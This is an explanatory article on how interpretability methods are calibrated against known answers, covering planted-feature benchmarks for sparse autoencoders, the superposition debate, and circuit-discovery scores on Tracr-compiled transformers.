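# Ground-truth tasks for calibrating interpretability methods

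## Why interpretability methods need tests with known answers

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network represents internally and how it computes its outputs. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the network's millions or billions of numerical weights, so nobody starts out with a description of how the network works. Researchers have developed many methods for producing such descriptions. To learn how often these methods err, and in what way, researchers test them on systems for which part of the right answer is already known. This known part is called the *ground truth*, and testing methods against it is called *calibration*.

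### A microprocessor as a test case

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brains. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) is a well-known test of this kind from their field. It applied standard neuroscience analyses to the MOS 6502, the chip inside the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier team had photographed the chip under a microscope and rebuilt its 3,510 transistors in software, so Jonas and Kording could record every transistor throughout the simulated chip's booting of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They also had the textbook account of how the chip works. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

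One analysis copied the lesion study, in which a neuroscientist looks at what an animal can no longer do after losing a piece of brain. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. They found 1,560 transistors that stopped every game, 200 that stopped two, and 186 that stopped exactly one. The rest made no difference. The transistors make up general-purpose parts such as adders, which have no special connection with any game, so it would be wrong to call those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Pitfall transistors".

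Other analyses were only partly wrong. A few transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though none of the five that Jonas and Kording display has a direct role in brightness. Using Granger causality, which measures whether one signal's past helps predict another's future, they correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds results. In Pitfall, they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. They also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components, some of which matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal. Those matches are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information. No analysis found the adders or the hierarchy they belong to.

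The experiment is partly to blame. Booting three games uses a narrow range of the chip's functions, and Jonas and Kording admit that the lesions would have meant more if they had controlled exactly which code was running. They also warn against generalising from chips to brains. Still, the brightness curves and the clock component look equally credible, and we need to know the chip's design to tell which one reflects a real signal and which is an accident.

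### The missing answer key

Someone studying a large language model can read every number in the network and rerun it with any part altered. But nobody knows the model's "true features", as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), so nobody can check whether a proposed list of them is correct. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that researchers often struggle to tell explanations that match the network from ones that merely sound plausible.

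Even careful work can produce an incomplete explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the case of networks trained on group operations, which generalise arithmetic and include composing rotations. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm using one branch of mathematics. A year later, Stander and colleagues called that account incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader framework covering the two.

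Training data sometimes fits two interpretations of a neuron equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. One neuron causes the model to choose the masculine "el doctor" in Spanish. If the neuron detects doctors, the model infers gender from profession, which looks like bias. If it detects men, there is no such problem. Telling the two apart requires inputs that break the pattern, such as a sentence about a female doctor.

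### The basic vocabulary

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. For example, when a model processes "The capital of France is", the hundreds or thousands of numbers it computes at layer 10 for the word "France" are one activation. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in activation space. If activations shift along one direction whenever the text is in French, that direction is a candidate for a "French text" feature. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes the related behaviour.

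A space of 1,000 dimensions has at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, networks store more features than that by letting the directions overlap. For instance, a plane can hold three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. The overlap makes the features interfere with one another. When one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along either of the others gives −0.5 instead of 0. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. It would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but other mechanisms can also produce such neurons.

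A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a known label, such as whether the current word begins with "s". A successful probe shows that the information is present, and Sharkey and colleagues stress that the network may nevertheless make no use of it. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, requires no labels. It is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units drawn from a large learned dictionary. For an activation a, it computes

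f = σ(E(a − b) + c)  and  â = Df + b,

where E, D, b and c are learned, σ is a function that leaves most entries of f at zero, and â is the rebuilt activation. Training reduces the squared error between a and â. The standard version adds a penalty on the size of f, while others simply cap the number of active units. Each unit is a *latent*, with a rule for when it fires (a row of E) and a direction that it writes (a column of D). One latent might fire on words beginning with "s" and write an "s-word" direction. Researchers hope that latents line up with the features of the model.

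A *transcoder* is a sparse network trained to predict a component's output from its input, so that it can replace the component. A researcher might replace a layer's MLP, the block that transforms each position separately, with a transcoder and then identify the few transcoder units that produced the output.

Researchers use the word *circuit* for a subset of components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. A standard example is the circuit that completes repeated sequences, so that the model predicts C after A B C A B. It uses two attention heads, the components that move information between positions. One head writes a trace of the previous token into each position, so the position of C carries a trace of B. The other head, working at the second B, uses that trace to locate C.

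To test such a claim, researchers use *ablation*, which removes a component's activation, or *patching*, which replaces the activation with one from another input. For example, they can take an activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is", insert it into a run on "the capital of France is", and check whether the model's answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". If it does, the component carries something that differs between the two prompts. The test doesn't show whether the component also carries what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

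*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation a network performs, not just its outputs. For example, the explanation "it adds column by column and carries the one" predicts every answer of a network that adds correctly, but it is unfaithful if the network works some other way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates faithfulness from legibility, since a readable explanation can be false and a true one can be too large to follow. Papers on circuits often use the word more narrowly, calling a circuit faithful if the behaviour fails without it and survives when the circuit runs alone. A circuit can pass both tests even if the researcher is wrong about what its parts do.

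### The scores

Suppose that 100 words in a sample of 1,000 begin with "s". A latent fires on 50 words, and 45 of those begin with "s". Its *precision*, the share of its firings that are right, is 45/50 = 0.90. Its *recall*, the share of the "s" words on which it fires, is 45/100 = 0.45. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.90 × 0.45 / (0.90 + 0.45) = 0.60. Plain accuracy would overstate how well this latent detects "s" words. The latent is right on 940 of the 1,000 words, but one that never fired would be right on 900.

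Real latents show the same imbalance. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports first-letter tests on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. SAEs with few latents active at a time tended to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, while those with many active latents showed the reverse. None matched an ordinary probe. Someone who inspects only the words on which a latent fires can judge its precision but not its recall.

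*Cosine similarity* compares two directions. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, its absolute value is typically around 0.04. A similarity of 0.4 between a latent and a true feature is therefore much higher than chance would be likely to produce for a single pair, though the two directions are still about 66 degrees apart.

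*Explained variance* measures how well an SAE reconstructs its input activations. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the activations, so perfect reconstruction scores 1 and always guessing the average scores 0. An SAE can score high without learning the true features. In one test on artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE explained 84% of the variance, but the average best cosine similarity between true and learned features was 0.375. On a real language model, researchers could have measured the explained variance but not the similarity, because the true features are unknown.

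### Five kinds of known answer

Test systems differ in how much of the answer they supply. One example is a network trained on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1.

| What is known | In the XOR network | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A property of the input | The first bit is 1 | The output, which also depends on the second bit |
| The correct output | Inputs 1 and 0 give 1 | The steps that lead there |
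| An intermediate variable | The network computes "both bits are 1" along the way | Whether it then uses "at least one, and not both" or "the sum, minus twice both" |
| The algorithm | "At least one, and not both" | Where each step happens |
| The weights or feature directions | Which neuron or direction carries "both", and which weights produce it | Very little, for this network |

Anyone with a copy of a network can read its weights as numbers. The last row also requires knowing what each weight is for.

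Knowing a network's output for every possible input can still leave its algorithm undecided. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons until it computed XOR perfectly, then enumerated its sub-networks. They found 85 that each computed XOR on their own, and each of these had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. Separately, they counted 56 formulas for XOR of the depth such a network could implement. The full four-row table of the network's behaviour therefore doesn't settle which algorithm it uses or where that algorithm is located. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps to predict and control the network. That is reasonable for many engineering purposes, but checking whether a claimed algorithm is correct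 requires a network whose algorithm is known from some other source.

Two transformers can run the same algorithm with different feature directions. Transformer layers read from and write to a shared vector, the residual stream, which has no preferred axes. Rotating that space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match changes every feature direction without changing the computation.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) similarly distinguishes what is true of the data from what is true of the model. The first letter of a word and the correct sum of two numbers are facts about the data, even if the network ignores them. Intermediate variables are easy to put in the wrong category. For example, a carry digit is part of ordinary written addition, but a given network may not compute one. Few settings provide everything listed in the table.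 Compiled models, whose weights a program generates from human-written code, come closest.

### What the tests are for

The simplest use of a test with a known answer is to count false positives, by running a method where the thing it is meant to find is absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a famous case from neuroscience, in which standard brain-scan analyses found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

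Missing a real circuit matters more for safety than reporting a false one. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an audit that reports "no deception circuit" after covering 30% of a model's computation. Wider coverage would help, but the report's reliability would still depend on the method's recall, the share of real circuits it finds. Recall can only be measured on cases where the circuit is known to exist.

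Known answers also make it possible to rank methods fairly. *Pando* (2026) compares white-box methods, which use a model's internals, with black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs, on models whose behaviour follows a known decision tree. Without such controls, an evaluation can give a high score to a plausible explanation that does not improve anyone's predictions, or credit a tool with information that asking the model directly would have produced. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso turned to artificial data because benchmarks on real language models were too noisy to distinguish SAE designs. They treat their test as a lower bound, because a design that fails on data built to satisfy its assumptions is unlikely to work elsewhere. This argument is sound when the assumptions do hold. It was less clear that they held for the microprocessor, and Jonas and Kording grant that tuning curves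 may be better justified in brains, whose areas are arguably more modular than the parts of a chip.

The scores also need checking. On a real model, nobody can compute an SAE's true quality, so researchers rely on substitute measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests several of these on artificial activations with 16,384 known feature directions, checking whether each measure rises and falls with the SAE's true quality. If a measure fails this check, a new method can rank higher on real models without being better at finding features.

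## Synthetic activations with planted features

Nobody knows a language model's true features, but a researcher can write a short program that makes artificial activations from features chosen in advance. The researcher trains an SAE on millions of these vectors and checks whether its dictionary contains the planted directions. This test shows whether an SAE finds the right features when they exist and have the form SAEs assume. It can't evaluate claims about circuits, because no network produces the vectors or computes anything with them.

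### How the program works

The program first picks N directions, d₁ to d_N, in a space of n dimensions, with N much larger than n. They are usually random, and all have length 1. For each sample, the program decides which features fire, in the simplest case by flipping a biased coin for each one. It sets zᵢ to 1 if feature i fires and to 0 otherwise. It then draws a strength mᵢ for each firing feature and adds everything up:

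a = z₁m₁d₁ + z₂m₂d₂ + … + z_N m_N d_N + b,

where b is a fixed offset, often zero. The SAE receives only a. The researcher also has the directions and a record of every firing, and can check separately whether a latent points the right way and whether it fires on the right samples.

Three features in a plane, drawn as arrows 120 degrees apart, show why the SAE's task is hard. If the first two fire together at strength 1, their sum has length 1 and points directly away from the third arrow. A single feature pointing that way would produce the same vector, so one sample isn't enough to tell which features are present. Many samples can be enough if the features rarely fire, because most non-zero samples then contain only one feature and lie along one of the three arrows.

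Signal processing researchers tested methods on sums like these long before anyone applied the methods to language models. In interpretability, the idea goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then restore it using a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. One network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from most samples, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon have a cosine similarity of 0.31 and the other pairs −0.81, so most of the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. Elhage and colleagues left open how far these results apply to real networks.

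In that experiment the network learned the directions, and the researchers read them off its weights. Later in 2022, Lee Sharkey and colleagues planted their own directions to test SAEs in the interim report *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*. They scored each planted feature by its cosine similarity to the nearest latent. Early tests of this kind typically had only about two features per dimension.

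### A benchmark with 16,384 features

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 per dimension. On average, 34 features fire in each sample. Base firing probabilities range from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.

The features also depend on one another. To make some fire together, the program draws correlated, normally distributed numbers, one per feature, and a feature fires if its number passes a threshold set by its firing rate. Of the features, 10,880 belong to a hierarchy of 128 trees, in which every feature below the root can fire only if its parent does. For example, "golden retriever" would require "dog". Siblings can't fire together, just as one animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Hierarchies like this are known to cause absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one.

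On average, each planted direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 to its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce the same crowding in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Gemma's actual number of features is unknown, even to within a factor of ten, and they list this among the benchmark's limitations.

Their main score for directions is the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), which, despite its name, is an average of cosine similarities. An algorithm pairs latents with planted features one to one to maximize their total similarity, and the MCC is the average over the pairs. The one-to-one rule prevents an SAE from getting credit twice for the same feature. Suppose there are two features, A and B, and two latents that have both learned A, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to A and 0.1 each to B. Averaging each latent's best match gives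 0.85, even though the SAE has missed B. The best one-to-one pairing gives (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million samples and scored how well each latent detected the planted feature closest to it. The Matryoshka SAE had the highest average F1, about 0.88, and the highest MCC, but its reconstructions were poor. It is trained to reconstruct the activation from the first part of its dictionary alone, and also from successively larger parts, which encourages the earliest latents to learn general features.

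Ordinary probes did much better. Trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features, they averaged an F1 of 0.974, so a linear classifier could recover almost all the information about those features. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAEs, which had no labels and only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. With so few latents, an SAE can often reduce its squared error by blending several features into one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the small dictionary deliberately, because they expect SAEs on language models to have fewer latents than the model has features, and they regard blending as the fault that designers need to fix. That is a sensible target for a benchmark, but with a small dictionary the gap of 0.09 combines the effect of too few latents with any other weakness in the SAEs. The MCC doesn't measure coverage, so an SAE that learned 4,096 features perfectly and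 none of the other 12,288 would score 1.

The most surprising result is that *matching pursuit* SAEs had the best reconstructions of the five designs but poor F1 and MCC. An ordinary SAE computes all its latents at once, whereas a matching pursuit SAE picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. The poor scores are surprising because each subtraction removes some interference, which ought to help with overlapping features.

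To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256, which forces the features to overlap more. As the overlap grew, the other designs explained less of the variance, while matching pursuit explained more even though its F1 and MCC fell. It explained more because it was fitting the accidental overlaps. Once the remainder no longer resembles any one planted feature, some latent will still fit it slightly, and using that latent improves the reconstruction whether or not the corresponding feature is present.

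When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made firing strengths more variable, every SAE design learned the features' directions better (higher MCC) but detected their firings less accurately (lower F1). Strong firings make a direction easier to learn, but weak firings are hard to tell from interference. Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1, probably because the SAEs merged features that often occur together.

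### Good reconstruction without the features

Korznikov and colleagues ran a smaller but in some ways harsher test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time and no hierarchy or correlation. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, matching the true number of features and the average number active, which nobody knows for a real model. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it.

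In the more realistic version, the most common features fired about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%.

These percentages count a feature that fires once in 300,000 samples the same as one that fires once in 16. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the common features. Under Korznikov and colleagues' distribution, the most common 7 to 9% of features account for roughly 50 to 60% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. TopK's result is therefore better than it looks for describing typical activations, but not for finding a rare feature, such as one that responds to an unusual trigger.

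The version with equal rates rules out this explanation. Every feature fired in one sample out of 160, and three of the designs still explained about 67% of the variance while recovering almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

Geometry helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct activations from directions that don't match the planted features. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes 0.35², or 12%, of its squared length. If the next nineteen subtractions did nearly as well, most of the vector would be gone, even though the directions were random. Korznikov and colleagues then compared trained SAEs with partly random ones on real language models.

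### Interference and its limits as an explanation

The two tests differ in how much the features interfere with one another. To check whether feature 1 is firing, we take the dot product of the activation with d₁. The result is the strength of feature 1 plus a contribution from every other firing feature whose direction overlaps with d₁. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have an overlap of 1/√n, positive or negative. If k other features fire at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel and add up to about √k × 1/√n, or √(k/n).

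| | SynthSAEBench | *Sanity Checks* |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| Average number firing | 34 | 20 |
| Typical overlap of two random directions | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Interference relative to the signal | √(34/768) ≈ 0.21 | √(20/100) ≈ 0.45 |
| Latents in the SAE | 4,096 | 3,200 |

The difference between 0.21 and 0.45 matters because thousands of silent features could look active by accident. If the interference follows a bell curve, then at 0.45 about 40 silent features in every sample read as high as a feature firing at full strength, while only 20 features are actually firing. At 0.21, a false reading that high occurs about once in 60 samples. These estimates are rough because they ignore hierarchy, correlation and differences in strength.

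Interference can't be the whole explanation, because TopK recovered nearly every feature under the same interference of 0.45 when the rates were equal. A single sample gives only a noisy estimate of a feature's direction, but over thousands of samples in which the feature fires, the accidental overlaps average out while the direction stays the same. The data contained enough information to find the features, and three of the four designs failed to use it.

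Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict cap of exactly 20 active latents per sample, which they suggest leaves training fewer ways to settle on a wrong dictionary. BatchTopK requires only an average of 20 across a batch. This looser rule fits the data better, because the coin flips make the number of firing features vary, typically by four or five either side of 20. If the strict cap does help, it probably does so by changing the course of training.

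Firing rates matter too. TopK fell from 99.9% to 43% when the rates became uneven, even with the same number of dimensions and the same average number of firing features. A feature that fires once in 300,000 samples gives the SAE very few examples to learn from, and missing it barely affects the average error. Checking only interference would miss this problem and whatever went wrong with the other three designs.

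### Are features directions?

The formula for a assumes that each feature has a single direction, that a stronger feature only makes the vector longer, and that features combine by addition. Real networks seem to break the first assumption in at least some cases. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange days of the week and months of the year in circles. A circle takes up two dimensions, so no single direction represents "day of the week". An SAE might cover the circle with seven latents, one per day, and it isn't obvious whether a benchmark should count that as success. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave such shapes out of SynthSAEBench, partly because they are hard to score.

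The circles are a mild exception, because a linear probe can still recover the day from them. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) challenges the other two assumptions through steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. He trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending on the vector's length. He also trained two vectors that steer towards different tasks when used separately but towards an unrelated third task when added together.

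Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave strangely, and an obvious objection is that a model may never produce anything like them by itself. He replies that nobody has defined what makes a vector natural. He sees no reason to think that vectors from SAEs, or from averaging activations, are more natural than his, and he invites critics to propose a definition that excludes his examples. He accepts that some directions may really be linear. The objection is fairly strong for planted-feature tests, because the formula describes the activations that ordinary text produces, while Hewitt's results show how a model responds to inserted vectors. His results are more troubling for anyone who plans to control a model by adding SAE directions to its activations.

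### Was superposition a misdiagnosis?

In 2020, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues described a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. This was the original example of superposition. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, retracted that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He writes that nothing later in the network reads out the combination of dog neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right shape.

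He blames the confusing late layers of InceptionV1 on faults in its architecture, and says weak tools made the confusion worse. He trained versions of the same size on the same data with a better architecture, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than unrelated ones. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (each neuron has two, one for positive and one for negative activations) have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He calls these audits preliminary and says the numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job.

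The essay drew excitement and doubt. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

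More detailed evidence came in November from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studied a newer Qwen model built as a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, but some had several unrelated ones. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether they would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than a near miss.

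Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated topics, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. In both cases, it adds the token "John". In Shone and Dunlap's sample, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

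Two replies question how far Goodfire's findings extend. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the count rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation involving 286,000 neurons is very long, even if each has a clear meaning. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate, which concerns what neurons mean, not how many a model needs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and asks for results on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt. These requests are reasonable because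 safety researchers care most about unusual inputs.

The dispute is less damaging to planted-feature tests than it seems, because neurons can respond to several features without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features. If the features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features. There is no superposition, because two features fit into two dimensions without overlapping. A network may also have superposition in some places and not others. In 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reported that early layers of language models represent many features through combinations of neurons, while middle layers seem to have neurons dedicated to particular features.

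Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, draws a similar distinction, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. A simple count supports the second point. A hypothetical model with 30 layers of 10,000 neurons, all writing to a stream of 2,500 dimensions, has 300,000 output directions, and at most 2,500 of them can be at right angles to one another. The rest must overlap or repeat, however clear each neuron's meaning is. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the same problem: even a perfect list of features would have to pass through the narrow stream, which can create apparent connections between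 components that don't work together.

Planted-feature tests are most relevant to the residual stream, where researchers often train SAEs. Random directions are a reasonable starting point there because the stream has no preferred axes, but they would be a poor model of MLP neurons if Cammarata is right. A method that treated each coordinate as a feature would fail on SynthSAEBench because the planted directions have no special relation to the coordinates, so the benchmark can't show whether SAE latents are better units than neurons.

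Cammarata's argument raises another problem, which applies even to the residual stream. He thinks neurons grow by adding related meanings. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". If related concepts also have similar directions in the residual stream, a feature's interference will come mostly from related features. SynthSAEBench uses a hierarchy to determine which features fire together, but it assigns their directions at random, so "golden retriever" is no closer to "dog" than to "tax return". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't model this geometry and suggest building generators on different assumptions, then checking which one makes SAEs train as they do on real language models.

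## Transformers built to run a known program

Testing a claim about a circuit, unlike testing an SAE, requires a whole network whose algorithm is known in advance. One way to get such a network is to write the algorithm first and then turn it into weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates short, human-readable programs into the weights of a working transformer.

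### A programming language shaped like a transformer

The programs are written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed the language so that its operations match the parts of a transformer. Its variables are sequences with one value per token. Two are built in, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on).

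An elementwise operation changes the value at each position without using any other position, as an MLP layer does. A program moves information between positions with `select` and `aggregate`, which together act roughly like an attention head. `select` compares every pair of positions and records which pairs satisfy some condition. `aggregate` then gives each position the average of the values at the positions selected for it. RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

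Lindner and colleagues' main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", it works as follows.

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

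### From code to weights

Tracr first converts the program into a graph and works out every value each variable could take. It turns each elementwise operation into an MLP, which for categorical variables is a lookup table, and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head. It then assigns these blocks to layers, reserves separate directions in the residual stream for each variable, and writes out the weight matrices.

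A head's attention weights come from a softmax function, which never outputs exactly zero. Tracr therefore multiplies the attention scores by 100, so that the head spreads its attention almost evenly over the positions the program selects and gives almost none to the rest. If the program selects nothing, the head attends to a special token at the start of the sequence.

The compiled model for the running fraction has two layers, each with an attention head followed by an MLP. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input token, its position, and a constant 1. The first attention head and the second MLP do nothing, and the head is there only because the architecture has to start with one. The first MLP computes `is_x` from the token and writes it into one of the two spare dimensions. The second attention head uses the position information to select which positions to attend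 to, averages `is_x` over them, and writes the result into the other spare dimension.

The true circuit therefore has four connections, or edges:

- input → first MLP, carrying the identity of the token;
- first MLP → second attention head, carrying `is_x`;
- input → second attention head, carrying the positions;
- second attention head → output, carrying the fraction.

### Scoring a proposed circuit

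This model has six components, including the input and output. Each can pass information to any later one through the residual stream, which makes 15 possible edges, 4 in the circuit and 11 outside it. Scoring a circuit-discovery method means checking whether it correctly keeps or drops each edge. If a method keeps five edges and three of them are in the circuit, its true-positive rate is 3/4 = 0.75 and its false-positive rate is 2/11 ≈ 0.18.

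Most methods have a threshold that controls how many edges they keep. Lowering the threshold usually raises both rates. Plotting one rate against the other across all thresholds gives the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) summarises the method's performance in one number. The AUC is 1 if the method ranks every true edge above every false one, and about 0.5 if it ranks them at random.

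A method can have a high AUC and still return mostly wrong edges when the true circuit is a small part of the network. If 10 of 1,000 possible edges are real, a method that finds 9 of them with a false-positive rate of 5% also returns about 50 wrong edges, so roughly 85% of its list is wrong.

### ACDC and its rivals on compiled models

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used this score to test ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the activation on that edge with one from a different, "corrupted" input. If the output hardly changes, ACDC permanently deletes the edge.

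Conmy and colleagues compared it with two older pruning methods that they adapted for the purpose. Subnetwork Probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components it can switch off. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their importance. Some of the test circuits came from people's analyses of language models, but Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. Two compiled models avoided that problem. One computes the running fraction, and the other reverses a list. These are the AUCs for edges:

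| | Fraction, corrupted activations | Reversal, corrupted activations | Fraction, zeros | Reversal, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SP | 0.525 | 0.193 | 0.829 | 0.801 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.679 | 0.577 |

ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did badly with corrupted activations, which Conmy and colleagues prefer in general. They write in their main text that ACDC beat both rivals on reversal, but HISP is well ahead in their table. They join the points of the ROC curve as steps, which is the least favourable way, so an AUC as low as 0.2 doesn't mean that a method did worse than guessing. A method whose only result was the example above, with rates of 0.75 and 0.18, would get an AUC of 0.61 with steps but 0.78 with straight lines.

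The answer key was also partly at fault. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that the key included edges that carry only positional information. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing such an edge's activation with one from another input changes nothing. With those edges removed from the key, and with SP and HISP adapted to evaluate edges directly, all three methods scored perfectly. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) later presented a method that learns which edges to keep and replaces the activations of the others with zeros. It also recovered both circuits perfectly. Researchers could still use these two models to detect a broken method, but no longer to rank the methods that worked.

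Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC fails even on a simpler network than these, a one-layer transformer they built by hand. Two attention heads feed an OR gate, so either head alone is enough to produce the output. When ACDC tries deleting the first head's edge, the output doesn't change because the second head still works, so ACDC removes that edge permanently. It then has to keep the second head's edge. ACDC therefore finds only one of the two inputs, as does SP, while HISP finds neither. If language models contain backup components, ACDC could miss some of them for the same reason.

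### Why compiled weights are unrealistic

The main objection to these tests is that compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero. Each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream, reserved for it in every layer, so a person can read the computation directly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled models also tend to have more layers than their programs need and far wider residual streams than usual. And RASP describes exact algorithms, whereas parts of a language model often just make some next words a little more or less likely.

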